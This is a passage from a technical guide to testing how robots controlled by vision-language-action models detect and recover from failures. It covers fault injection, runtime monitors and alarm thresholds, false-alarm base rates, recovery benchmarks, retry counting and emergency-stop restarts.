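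The choice of part matters as much. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint at a time on a simulated seven-joint arm. π0.5 completed 97% of the LIBERO tasks with a healthy arm and an average of 48% with a locked joint, ranging from 0% for the second joint to 87% for the sixth. Greatly increased friction, which leaves every position within reach, still cut the average to between 55% and 61%. In some runs they also freed the joint partway through, and the robot finished its task less often the longer the joint had been stuck, so the test plan should cover fault duration too.

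Each trial's record needs separate times for the fault, its detection and each alert. Suppose a tester freezes the warehouse robot's scanner at 10 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at 11.5 seconds, the robot's lamp comes on at 11.6, and a message reaches the supervisor's console at 19. If that message never arrives, nobody will come to help, even though the failure isn't strictly silent because a monitor caught it. (How people react to an unannounced failure is a separate test.) The tester also needs runs without a fault, ideally with the injection software loaded but idle, because that software can slow the robot's computer enough to trip an alarm by itself.

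Testers should decide beforehand what counts as a correct alarm. The arm with its sixth joint locked still finished most of its tasks, but a monitor that looks for faults should raise an alarm in all of those runs. Most monitors for learned models predict whether the task will fail, and by that standard an alarm in a run that ends well is false, even if a joint has jammed. Under Or's definition of a silent failure, however, a robot that succeeds on bad evidence has still failed, so an alarm can be correct even when the task succeeds. The easiest approach is to score each run both ways and report both results.

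### FailBench, a simulator for breaking robots

Some faults are too expensive or dangerous to cause on a real machine. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FailBench, which causes them in simulation. It runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and puts a wheeled robot, a mobile robot with an arm, or a fixed arm into household scenes. It can inject 19 faults: seven in the motors and joints, six in the sensors, three in the gripper and three in the power supply. Each starts suddenly or builds up gradually, has four degrees of severity, and can be temporary or permanent. FailBench changes properties of the simulated machine itself, such as motor strength or joint limits, whereas simpler tools only add noise to the commands. The simulator logs every contact and its force.

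In their published experiment, Nguyen and colleagues simulated only dropped objects. An arm carried an object along four routes, 60 times each, with a 25% chance of dropping it on each run. They had calculated a risk score for each route in advance, based on how likely a dropped object was to land on something and how bad that would be. Two routes had almost equal risk scores, 0.35 and 0.36, but their simulated damage scores were 3.33 and 0.4. With only about 15 drops per route, some of that gap may be chance, but it is still a good reason to simulate drops as well as calculate their risk.

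FailBench measures what a simulated robot hits when it fails, and its formula assumes that nothing detects the failure first. To test detection, a tester would have to attach a monitor to the robot and log its alarms alongside the contacts. The tester would also have to add a frozen camera, a lost communication link and a wrong map to the list of faults.

### The frozen picture

A camera that keeps sending a frozen picture that still looks valid is a good example of a silent failure, like a scanner that keeps resending its last good scan. A black picture is much easier to catch because a simple brightness check will find it.

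Suh and colleagues compared black and frozen camera images directly. With a black image from the scene camera, which overlooks the table, π0.5 completed 29% of its tasks and GR00T 52%. With a frozen image from the same camera, both completed less than 10%. A frozen image is hard to detect partly because the robot's commands look normal at first. They also compared the direction of each movement command with the direction in a normal run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With a frozen wrist camera, the median was at least 0.99 for the first 20 steps, or about one second, but close to zero between steps 50 and 79. A monitor that checks only the commands therefore has almost no evidence of the fault during the first second, and the arm may be well off course by the time the commands look wrong.

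A frozen picture also led to more unsafe movement than a black one. When the wrist camera failed at the start of a run, GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen picture and 3% with a black one. π0.5 moved other objects on the table in 43% of runs with a frozen picture and 5% with a black one. But if the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both models dropped the object more often with a black picture.

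Trials on a real WidowX arm, ten per condition, partly agreed with the simulation. π0.5 put a block in a bowl ten times out of ten with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera, five times with a frozen scene camera, and never when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which a count of successes would not show. In simulation, frozen pictures tended to push joints towards their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

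Comparing consecutive frames is a reasonable first check for a frozen camera, because noise in a real sensor makes exact repeats rare, but a short loop of old frames would pass it. A stronger check compares the picture with the joint sensors. If the arm has swung 20 centimetres and the gripper hasn't moved in the picture, the picture is old. This check can't detect a freeze while the robot is standing still, so a test should include a freeze during a pause and measure how far the robot moves afterwards before the alarm sounds.

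### What a runtime monitor watches

Engineers can write checks like these for faults they have thought of. Learned models also fail in ways nobody anticipated, such as closing the gripper just beside a cup. Researchers have built runtime monitors for such cases. At each step, most of these monitors compute a risk score from some signal from the robot and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. They differ mainly in the signal they use.

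The systems from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, though some of their parts are still used as baselines. REFLECT (2023) summarised a robot's run to explain what had gone wrong. Sentinel (2024) combined two checks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which is unrelated to the simulator of the same name, describes the first as a test of whether the model's actions are statistically consistent, which catches erratic behaviour. The second used a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the robot was making progress. The two complement each other because a robot can act consistently without making progress, for example by pushing steadily against a closed drawer. However, the consistency check is slow because it has to sample several possible actions from the model. In one comparison it took 224 milliseconds per check, while the robot's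 own model needed 67 to choose its actions.

SAFE (2025) uses the robot model's *hidden states*, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A small classifier learns from successful and failed runs to turn these numbers into a failure score. Researchers usually know that a run failed but not when it started to go wrong, so SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out that this teaches the classifier to treat many normal movements as failures. To train their own monitor, they compare only the highest-scoring step of a failed run with that of a successful run, and push the first score above the second by a set margin. A further training term encourages the score to stay low before its sharpest rise and high after it.

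FAIL-Detect (2025) needs no examples of failure, which are scarce and expensive to collect. It condenses the model's inputs and outputs into a single score and learns which scores are normal in successful runs, so that anything unusual raises the score. But unusual runs are not always failures. A new tablecloth may raise the score of a run that is going well. The score may also stay low when the camera freezes on an image from a healthy moment, because that image looks familiar by itself.

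Other monitors use a vision-language model to judge whether a step worked. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained one, *Guardian*, on more than 36,000 examples. After each step, the model receives the instruction and pictures from before and after, writes out its reasoning, and then answers whether the step succeeded. To get enough failures for training, they made their own. In simulation, they changed the arm's actions, for instance so that the gripper never closed. With real recordings, they kept the movement but changed the written instruction, or replaced the final picture with the first so that nothing appeared to have happened. On three sets of real-robot data that it hadn't trained on, Guardian judged between 77% and 86% of steps correctly.

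All of these monitors assess the past or present. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to assess the next action before the robot takes it. One network turns the current image into a compact description and gives it a risk score. A second network uses that description and the robot's planned movements to predict what the description will be afterwards. The scoring part of the first network then rates the prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high. When Liu and colleagues gave the second network movements from a different run of the same task, its results got clearly worse, so it does depend on the action. Foresight, another system from 2026, also monitors a network that predicts the effects of actions.

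### Setting the alarm threshold

Many of these monitors use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses successful runs to set the score at which the alarm goes off.

In a simple version, the tester collects 99 successful runs that were not used to train the monitor and records the monitor's highest score in each. To limit false alarms to at most 10% of successful runs, the tester sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

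Scores often rise or fall over the course of a normal run, so Park and colleagues let the threshold vary with time:

threshold at time t = average score of good runs at time t + margin at time t

The method sets the margins so that the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run stays below the chosen limit, however good or bad the monitor is. Its main weakness is that it guarantees nothing about missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 10% limit but raise alarms in only about 10% of failed runs.

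The 10% is also an average, so with one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%. An overall rate of 10% across five equally common tasks could mean 5% on four of them and 30% on the fifth, so testers should count false alarms for each task separately.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which roughly means that if someone shuffled the new run in with the old ones, nothing would distinguish it. Evening light, a different product, a worn gripper or an update to the robot's model can all break this. If a change of lighting raises every score, half of the good runs might reach a level that only one in ten used to reach. If the scores fell instead, the false alarms would stop but the misses would increase, and the owner might mistake the drop in alarms for a good sign.

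Navasardyan and colleagues call calibration under changed conditions an open problem. They report that monitors based on hidden states lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. One remedy is to include such changes in the training and calibration runs. Another, used by Foresight, is to adapt the threshold. A tester can check the threshold by repeating a batch of good runs after each change. If a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% produces 30 in 100 good runs, it needs resetting.

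### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of good runs it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Park and colleagues tested monitors on OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, and held back some LIBERO tasks to see how the monitors performed on unfamiliar ones. FAIL-Detect's score had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.55 on unfamiliar ones. A method that compares the robot's state with stored examples fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and another measure of unfamiliarity fell from 0.67 to 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A warehouse's existing monitor may therefore not work as well when its robot starts handling a new kind of load. Park and colleagues report that their own method outperformed the others on both familiar and unfamiliar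 tasks.

Changing the robot's model can matter more than changing the task. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, one version of SAFE scored 0.87 on the π0 model and 0.53 on OpenVLA, on the same set of tasks. FAIL-Detect's scores on the two models differed by nearly the same amount. Its score on OpenVLA also differed between the two studies, at 0.66 in one and 0.53 in the other. Their set-ups differed, and the higher figure varied by about 0.09 between repeats. A published score is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the actual robot.

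ReAP averaged 0.80 across four simulated settings. Liu and colleagues then tried it on a real robot, where it scored 0.71 at folding cloth, 0.90 at stacking plates and 0.80 at picking cubes. The monitor recorded its alarms but didn't stop the robot. This is a good design where it is safe, because the tester can see how each run ends. If the robot stops at every alarm, the tester often can't tell whether the alarm was false.

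Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 vision-language models a harder test of transfer. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and asked each model whether the robot had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures had not been staged. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63 overall, but its results depended heavily on the source. It scored 0.85 on failures produced the same way as its training data and 0.50 on recordings of a different arm picking objects from bins. All five models built to detect failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

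The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but in assembly work, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor. Cropping the picture to the decisive area helped the best model by about two points. Newer models may do better, but the study used only pictures, and force sensors are a more obvious way to detect a peg that isn't seated.

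### Two thousand frozen cameras

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor against a frozen camera picture. The monitor uses the arm's joint positions and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the picture and how it should move, then compares this with what the camera shows. It also checks the timestamps and whether the picture resembles earlier ones. If the picture is only late, the monitor tries to correct for the delay. If the picture stays frozen, the monitor switches to a safe-failure procedure. It blocks further recovery attempts, may make one small reverse movement, and then holds the arm still with the gripper's last command unchanged. This keeps the robot from dropping what it is carrying, but also from releasing something it has caught by mistake.

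The simulated trials covered 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs of each. Partway through every run, both cameras froze on a single frame and stayed frozen until the end. Without protection, the robot completed 3% of its tasks. With ActFovea, all 2,000 runs ended in what Yu and colleagues call a timely safe failure. The robot took an average of two more small steps after detection, compared with 259 when the hold and safe-failure parts were switched off.

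Those results are impressive, but the comparison with other methods makes ActFovea look better than it should. A simpler monitor that held the robot still whenever the picture was old had a 100% rate of "unprotected" failures, even though it was holding the robot in 97% of its checks. The study counted any run that didn't complete the task as unprotected unless it reached a formal end state in time, so a robot that mostly stood still got the same label as one that flailed. There is good reason to want a formal end state, since a robot that only pauses may start again on bad data. But a tester who cares about collisions should also compare how far each robot moved.

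The two-step figure also starts at detection, not when the picture froze. The study required detection within a set limit, but calculating how far the arm travelled on an old picture requires the whole interval, starting at the freeze. The study also ran entirely in simulation, where the gripper's calculated position is more exact than on a real arm with a slightly bent camera mount.

A second trial in the same study shows that needless stops can keep a robot from finishing its tasks. Yu and colleagues delayed the pictures by three frames without freezing them. The unprotected robot completed 76% of its tasks. With the simple monitor, which made the robot hold whenever a picture was late, it completed none. With ActFovea, which distinguishes late pictures from frozen ones, it completed 86%. In runs with no disturbance, success with ActFovea was about the same as without it, so false stops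 don't appear to have caused many failures.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 50 fail. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs. The monitor's balanced accuracy is 0.90, as high as ReAP's best result on a real robot.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
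| All runs | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are real. The five failures in the "No alarm" column go unnoticed unless a person sees them.

The less often a robot fails, the smaller the share of a monitor's alarms that are real. If only five runs in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would raise about 104 alarms, and fewer than five would be real. Failures are far more common in research tests. The robots in ReAP's real trials failed in 25% to 50% of their runs, and 54% of the recordings in Navasardyan and colleagues' benchmark show failures. If half of all runs failed, 90% of this monitor's alarms would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of failures caught and the rate of false alarms on good runs, then use the robot's own failure rate to work out what share of alarms would be real.

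Reducing false alarms helps most here. Cutting them from 10% of good runs to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 32% to 83%. Catching every failure with the same false alarm rate would raise that share only to 34%.

### What a stop costs and what a miss costs

Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. If each alarm takes $5 of somebody's time and each unnoticed failure costs $200, 50 failures would cost $10,000 without a monitor. With the monitor, 140 alarms would cost $700 and five missed failures would cost $1,000, a total of $1,700. The monitor is well worth having, even though two thirds of its alarms are false.

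A lower threshold might catch 98% of failures and raise false alarms in 30% of good runs. It would produce 334 alarms and one miss and cost $1,870, slightly more than the original threshold. If a miss cost more than about $240, the lower threshold would be cheaper. A robot that handles boxes of paper and one that handles glass bottles could reasonably use the same monitor with different thresholds.

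The sums don't account for the fact that people who get three alarms a day, most of them false, may stop checking. A stop can also be dangerous by itself, as in the Pony.ai crash, so the harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next, which needs its own tests. Injuries have no sensible dollar value, so where a miss could cause one, the tester should first set the highest acceptable rate of misses, then look for the lowest rate of false alarms the monitor can achieve without exceeding it.

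### Detection delay

An alarm that comes too late may be no better than a miss. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that the later a correction came after a disturbance, the fewer runs it could save. Testers should therefore report the detection delay, the time from the start of the failure to the first alarm, along with misses and false alarms.

With an injected fault, the clock starts at a known moment. With a natural failure, somebody has to watch the recording and decide when things began to go wrong. Liu and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much of the run had passed at the first alarm, and counting a miss as the whole run. They combine all three measures in one score:

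score = ½ × (average over failed runs of the share of the run still left at the alarm + share of good runs with no alarm)

A missed failure adds nothing to the average. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that raises an alarm at the first step of every run. ReAP averaged 0.71 in simulation. For comparison, a monitor that caught 90% of failures, each halfway through the run, and raised false alarms in 10% of successful runs would score 0.675.

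Early alarms mean little if a method also raises them in most successful runs. Diff-DAgger, an older method, raised alarms in failed π0 runs after 16% of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53. Together, these figures imply that it also raised alarms in at least three quarters of the successful runs.

For a real robot, a deadline is more useful than a share of the run. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second when its scanner freezes 3 metres from a rack. The robot needs 0.96 metres to stop, which leaves about 2 metres, or 1.7 seconds, for the monitor to raise the alarm. If the monitor takes two seconds, the robot hits the rack, and the tester should count the run as a miss even though the monitor detected the failure.

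A model like Guardian checks a step only after it has ended, which is too late to prevent that collision. Other failures allow much more time. For example, such a model could catch a pallet left in the wrong bay before the robot logs it as delivered and drives away.

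## Testing whether the robot can recover by itself

A warehouse robot that detects it has left a pallet in the wrong bay can call a person or move the pallet itself. Moving it saves the person a walk, but recovery needs its own tests because it involves more driving and lifting by a machine that has just made a mistake.

Testers can start the robot in a failed state, for example with a pallet already in the wrong bay, so that they can give two robots the same problem. They can also cause a failure midway through a task, which also tests whether the robot notices the failure. A robot that recovers when it starts in the failed state, but not when the same failure happens mid-task, probably has a detection problem that better repair skills won't fix.

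### What to measure

The main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = failures after which the robot finished its task without help ÷ all failures

The recovery rate is the share of all failures, including unnoticed ones, that the robot recovers from. Suppose a tester causes 50 failures, and the robot notices 40, tries to recover from each of those, and succeeds 30 times. Its recovery rate is 60%, but a log that counts only recovery attempts will show 75%.

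*Recovery time* runs from the start of the failure until the robot can resume its task. The tester sets a limit, and a run that exceeds it counts as not recovered. *New damage* is whatever the robot breaks, drops or knocks over after the failure. Testers should compare it with the damage in runs where the robot just stopped, because stopping would not prevent some of it, such as damage from a box that was already falling. *Human help* is the share of failures in which a person stepped in, along with the minutes they spent.

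A high success rate can hide a low recovery rate because failures are rare. If f is the share of runs in which something goes wrong (once at most) and r is the recovery rate, then

success rate = (1 − f) + f × r

If 4% of runs go wrong, a robot that never recovers succeeds in 96% of runs, and one that recovers three times out of four succeeds in 99%. If new packaging makes 40% of runs go wrong, the first robot drops to 60% and the second to 90%.

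Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, counted recoveries separately in 320 runs on a cheap desktop arm. They counted a failure as recovered if the robot got back to a valid state and carried on, which is a looser definition than the one above. Some of their results:

| Model | Task | Successful runs | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Move a pen | 15 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
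| Wall-X | Put a pen in a holder | 16 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| π0.5 | Put a pen in a holder | 13 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| π0.5 | Pack snacks in a box | 11 of 20 | 6 of 12 |

π0.5 succeeded less often at packing snacks than at placing the pen, but it recovered from a larger share of its failures. Over all four tasks, recovery rates ranged from 3% for SmolVLA to 31% for π0.5.

These rates depend on what counts as a recovery opportunity. ACT failed all 20 of its colour-sorting runs, yet the study lists only seven recovery opportunities in them. Counting at least one for every failed run would cut ACT's overall rate from 6.5% to under 4%. A test plan should define what counts as a recovery opportunity before the first run.

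### Benchmarks that start from a failure

In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,178 simulator states, each saved when a robot's attempt at a task went wrong. They had six models attempt the 130 simulated LIBERO tasks and did not inject any faults. A vision-language model located and graded each failure, and four people reviewed its labels. Each test run starts from one of these states, with objects shifted by up to 2 centimetres, and the robot has to finish the original task.

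OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks but only 20.8% of those that began from a failed state. Its results on LIBERO-100, the group that contains 100 of the 130 tasks, show where it struggled:

| Level | What recovery requires | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the same action | 39.4% |
| 2 | Change the grasp or the approach | 20.6% |
| 3 | Put the object right first, then resume | 10.1% |
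| 4 | Clear something else out of the way | 0% |

None of the six models recovered from a level 4 failure in this group. The states come from several models' failures, and half of the test runs start with the gripper closed, so the 20.8% doesn't estimate how often OpenVLA-OFT would recover from its own failures.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained two models on human demonstrations of recovery. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose to 25.4%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell to 96.6%. GR00T had more room to improve on ordinary tasks but gained only 0.7 points on them. One plausible reason is that the models learned what to do from a failed state but not how to recognize one.

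The benchmark's consistency score equals one minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates across tasks, so a robot that never recovers from a failure gets a perfect score. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy had the highest consistency, 0.88, although it recovered from at most 31% of failures at any level in any group of tasks.

LIBERO-Recover covers missed grasps, bad placements, collisions and displaced objects. It leaves out frozen cameras, jammed joints, lost links and people, and it doesn't measure damage. All of its test states are recoverable. A tester should add some unrecoverable ones, such as a smashed jar or an object out of reach, and credit a robot that stops and calls for help.

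Other benchmarks inject the failures. *CARE* (2026) describes FSR-Bench, which scores how well two-armed robots correct themselves after their movements deviate from the plan. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports that its method raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% on LIBERO tasks with injected failures. Before the robot starts, the method predicts what stages of the task will look like, then steers the robot back towards one of them after a failure. The test timed recovery to match the injected failure, so the result shows how well the method works with a nearly perfect failure detector.

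### Retrying and backing up

The simplest recovery method is to open the gripper, move back and run the same model again. This can be enough if the robot missed a cup that is still where it was. If the cup has fallen over, the model may keep reaching for an upright one. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' simulations, models approached a fallen juice carton as if it were standing, and repeated attempts often made the situation worse. Many models have seen few examples of recovery because their training demonstrations usually contain no failures, as *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

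*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) introduces Backtrack, a method that retraces the arm's recent path before trying again. It works with a *frozen* model, one that is not retrained. Like SAFE, it adds a small network that turns the model's hidden states into a failure score. When the score exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the model and plays the arm's recent movements in reverse. It uses the movements the arm actually made, because an arm that was pushing against a table may not have moved as commanded. The model then resumes from the earlier position, with at most three retreats per run.

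On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, Backtrack raised SmolVLA's success rate from 61.0% to 68.4%, π0.5's from 94.7% to 96.3% and π0-FAST's from 85.3% to 92.4%. The models had the same time limit with and without Backtrack, so extra time alone doesn't explain the gains.

These are net gains, because a retreat can also spoil a run that was going well. Landeg and Tambe write the change in the success rate as

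change = c × F − b × S

F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without the recovery method, c is the share of failures it rescues, and b is the share of successes it spoils. If the method rescued 25% of failures and spoiled 2% of successes, success would rise by 8.5 points for SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, where 39% of runs fail. It would fall by 1.8 points for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, an easier set where only 0.8% fail. Testers therefore have more need to try recovery on runs that would succeed without it when the robot already performs well.

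Backtrack can't put displaced objects back. If the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object, the gripper opens, and because the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, it may release a glass slightly above the table. On a real robot, the return path may also have become blocked. Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack only in simulation, so anyone moving it to hardware should place a soft obstacle on the return path and check that the arm stops for it.

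### A separate policy for repairs

Another approach is to train a second policy that only puts the scene right. *RecoveryChaining* (2025) describes one that takes over when the robot's sensors reveal a failure. Recova, a system that Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, tested on real two-armed robots, combines such a policy with human help:

1. A vision-language model compares recent pictures with the starting scene. If something is wrong, it names a repair, such as "push the stuck ring down".
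2. If the recovery policy has learned that repair, it gets a fixed time to carry it out. If it hasn't, or if it fails, a person does the repair and the robot later learns from the demonstration.
3. After an automatic repair, the vision-language model checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt.
4. The arm returns to its home position and the original task policy starts again.

If the model stalls without disturbing anything, a person demonstrates the task itself. After two human interventions in a row, a person performs the whole next attempt, which prevents an endless cycle of failure and repair.

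The robots attempted four tasks, 20 times each. The original policy succeeded in 23.8% of runs. Retraining it on successful runs and human demonstrations raised this to 77.5%, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement came from retraining, but the recovery skills cut failures from 18 to 10 out of 80 runs.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues also tracked how often the robot needed human help with one task, drawing a mahjong tile. People took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. This is promising, but the sample is very small. A robot that still needed help in 30% of runs would have about an 8% chance of getting through seven without it. In a later session with four stations, people were in control for 11% of the total station time.

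The same vision-language model decides whether something is wrong and whether the repair has worked, so a fault it cannot detect could pass both checks. A tester can check for this with scenes that only look restored, such as a ring that sits slightly crooked on its peg.

### Choosing a repair by predicting its result

*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no separate failure detector. At regular points in a task, the system moves the camera to several positions, locates the target object and prepares up to three options: continue as planned, choose new movements from a better camera position, or plan a fresh approach to the object. One network predicts how the scene will look at the same future moment under each option, and a second network scores the predicted progress. The robot takes the highest-scoring option, or continues as planned if there is a tie.

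On five simulated tasks, Wen and colleagues hid the target object or made it slip. π0.5 succeeded in 13.3% of these runs by itself and in 21.7% with the best fixed repair strategy. Choosing between repairs with ForkCast raised success to 30.0%, but 70% of the runs still failed. The camera also has to look around before every decision, so a test should include the time this adds to runs where nothing goes wrong.

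### Replanning with a language model

A language model can review the robot's work and suggest corrections in words. *FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) pairs π0.5 with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. π0.5 proposes a short sequence of movements, and the software decides whether GPT-6 Astra should review it. The software requests fewer reviews for stages that have gone well in earlier runs.

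After a review finds an error, every sequence is reviewed until the error is resolved. GPT-6 Astra first guides a repair on the spot, such as picking up a dropped bottle. If that doesn't work, the software selects a stage that a review confirmed earlier in the run, such as two toys in the basket, and the robot works towards it with new movements. Before normal operation resumes, GPT-6 Astra checks separately that the robot has reached that stage and that the original fault is gone.

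FastHarness completed 63 of 65 runs across four simulated tasks, with an average success rate of 97.2% per task. The comparison figure of 80% comes from another team's report on a system that reviewed every sequence, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the tests. Speed is a larger obstacle, because runs took 52 minutes on average even after the system had gained experience. In the two tasks with a full time breakdown, the reviewer took up 82% and 90% of the time. That delay may be acceptable for sorting toys, but it makes the reviewer too slow to respond when a box is sliding off a shelf.

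All 16 recoveries in the first eight object-sorting runs ended with a return to normal operation. But in one clothes-folding run, GPT-6 Astra carried out 20 reviews without starting a recovery, and the task failed. A recovery rate based on attempts would be 100% for the sorting runs and would omit the folding run, which had no attempts. Testers need an independent check of the finished task to find such failures. The number of reviews is also a poor measure of safety, because 20 reviews by the same model can all miss the same mistake.

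### When retries hide a worsening part

Automatic recovery can hide a worn part or a bad model for months. If a robot retries until it succeeds and doesn't report the failed attempts, its owner sees the finished tasks but not that the robot is taking longer and bumping into more things.

Suppose a robot picks boxes from a shelf and may retry each grasp up to five times. In 2% of tasks the box is missing, so the robot makes no grasp and the task fails. In January, the gripper misses 9% of its grasps. By June its rubber pads have worn and it misses 23%.

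| Per 1,000 tasks | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 980 | 980 |
| Successful at the first attempt | 892 | 755 |
| Retries | 97 | 293 |

The success rate stays at 98% while retries per task triple. Even in June, the chance of missing six times in a row is about 1 in 6,800. If each retry takes eight seconds, the time lost per 1,000 tasks rises from 13 minutes to 39.

Turning off retries would make the wear obvious, but it would also send a person to the shelf for hundreds of boxes the robot could have picked up. It is better to cap the retries, count them and report them. With a cap of one, the success rate in this example would have fallen from 97.2% to 92.8%, which a manager would probably notice. A low cap may reduce success rates only slightly in other cases too. When Landeg and Tambe varied the limit on π0.5's retreats from one to five, the success rates stayed within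 0.6 points of one another.

Counting retries detects the problem sooner. If misses are independent, the number of retries, 97 in January, would normally vary by about 10 between batches of 1,000 tasks. An alert at 130 would rarely go off by chance, and it would catch the wear once the gripper was missing about 12% of its grasps. Separate counts for each robot, part and software version also help to find the cause. A worn pad usually produces a slow rise on one robot, while a bad model tends to produce a sudden rise on every robot that received the update.

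The reports should include retries in successful runs. π0-FAST succeeded in 92.4% of runs and retreated in 33.7%, so at least 26% of runs included a retreat and still succeeded. Failure-First calls for recovery paths that are "explicit, inspectable, and testable". For harmless retries, such as those after a missed grasp, a daily count with an alert level is enough, but a retry after a collision should send the supervisor a message immediately.

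Testers can check the limit on retries by making the task impossible, for example by fastening a box to the shelf. The robot should stop at the limit and ask for help, and the log should show every attempt. Testers should then cancel the task, send it again and restart the robot to check whether any of these steps resets the retry counter. If one does, the robot could keep retrying indefinitely, a few attempts at a time.

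### Restarting after an emergency stop

A robot must stop trying to recover by itself when someone presses the emergency stop. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, and the DGUV guide both require a separate start command to restart the machine after the button is released. The person who releases the button may not know why someone pressed it, or be able to see a colleague reaching into the gripper to clear a jam.

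Before giving the start command, a person should check that everyone is clear, that the cause of the stop is gone and that the robot, its tool and its load are undamaged. The robot must also check that its sensor data is fresh, that its joints are in their expected positions and whether it is still holding anything. It should discard any movements it had planned before the stop. Many learned models plan several movements at a time, and the rest of an old plan could send the arm to where a person has since put their hand.

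A part-finished task makes a good test because the software's record of progress can easily fail to match the actual state of the arm or the object. The tester presses the emergency stop while the arm is carrying a box to a bin, then changes one thing before restarting. A soft dummy load and an empty cell keep the trial safe if the robot recovers incorrectly.

| What the tester does during the stop | What the robot should do |
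|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Stay still when the button is released, then move slowly at first after the start command |
| Takes the box out of the gripper | Notice that the gripper is empty and abandon the placement |
| Moves the bin | Look for the bin again before moving towards it |
| Switches the power off and on | Keep its grip, or warn people before the gripper opens |
| Holds down the start button while releasing the stop | Stay still until someone lets go of the start button and presses it again |

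After releasing the emergency stop, the tester should wait at least a minute before pressing start, because a program with a delayed retry may not move until its timer expires. The recording should show the arm's position, the grip force, each button press and the time when the camera took the picture used for the first new movement. If that picture was taken before the stop, the robot fails the test even if the box lands in the bin.

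## Testing the handoff to a person on the spot

When a robot stops at its retry limit and asks for help, somebody still has to deal with the problem in time. The test therefore has to include people, such as a driver in the seat, a worker beside the robot cell, a surgeon at a console or a safety monitor in a test car. People vary much more than brakes do, and the same person can react quite differently from one trial to the next.

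### Five steps to time separately

A handoff has five steps. The total time doesn't show which of them went wrong, so a tester needs a separate measurement for each.

| Step | How to measure it with a driver | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Record when the sound, light or vibration starts in the cabin | The message appears only on a screen the driver isn't looking at |
| Attention | Use an eye-tracking camera to find the first look at the road | The driver looks down to read the warning |
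| Understanding | Stop the simulator, blank the screen and ask what is wrong and where the nearest car is | The driver thinks the car has seen the obstacle |
| Action | Log every steering, brake and accelerator input | The driver changes lanes without checking for traffic |
| Confirmation | Compare the car's log with the driver's own account of who was steering | The driver lets go of the wheel, thinking the car has control |

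Understanding is the hardest step to time, because a tester can't see it happen. One way to estimate it is to stop the simulator after two seconds in some runs and after four or six in others, ask participants about the situation, and find the delay after which most people answer correctly. Each participant should get only a few of these questions, or they will start preparing for them.

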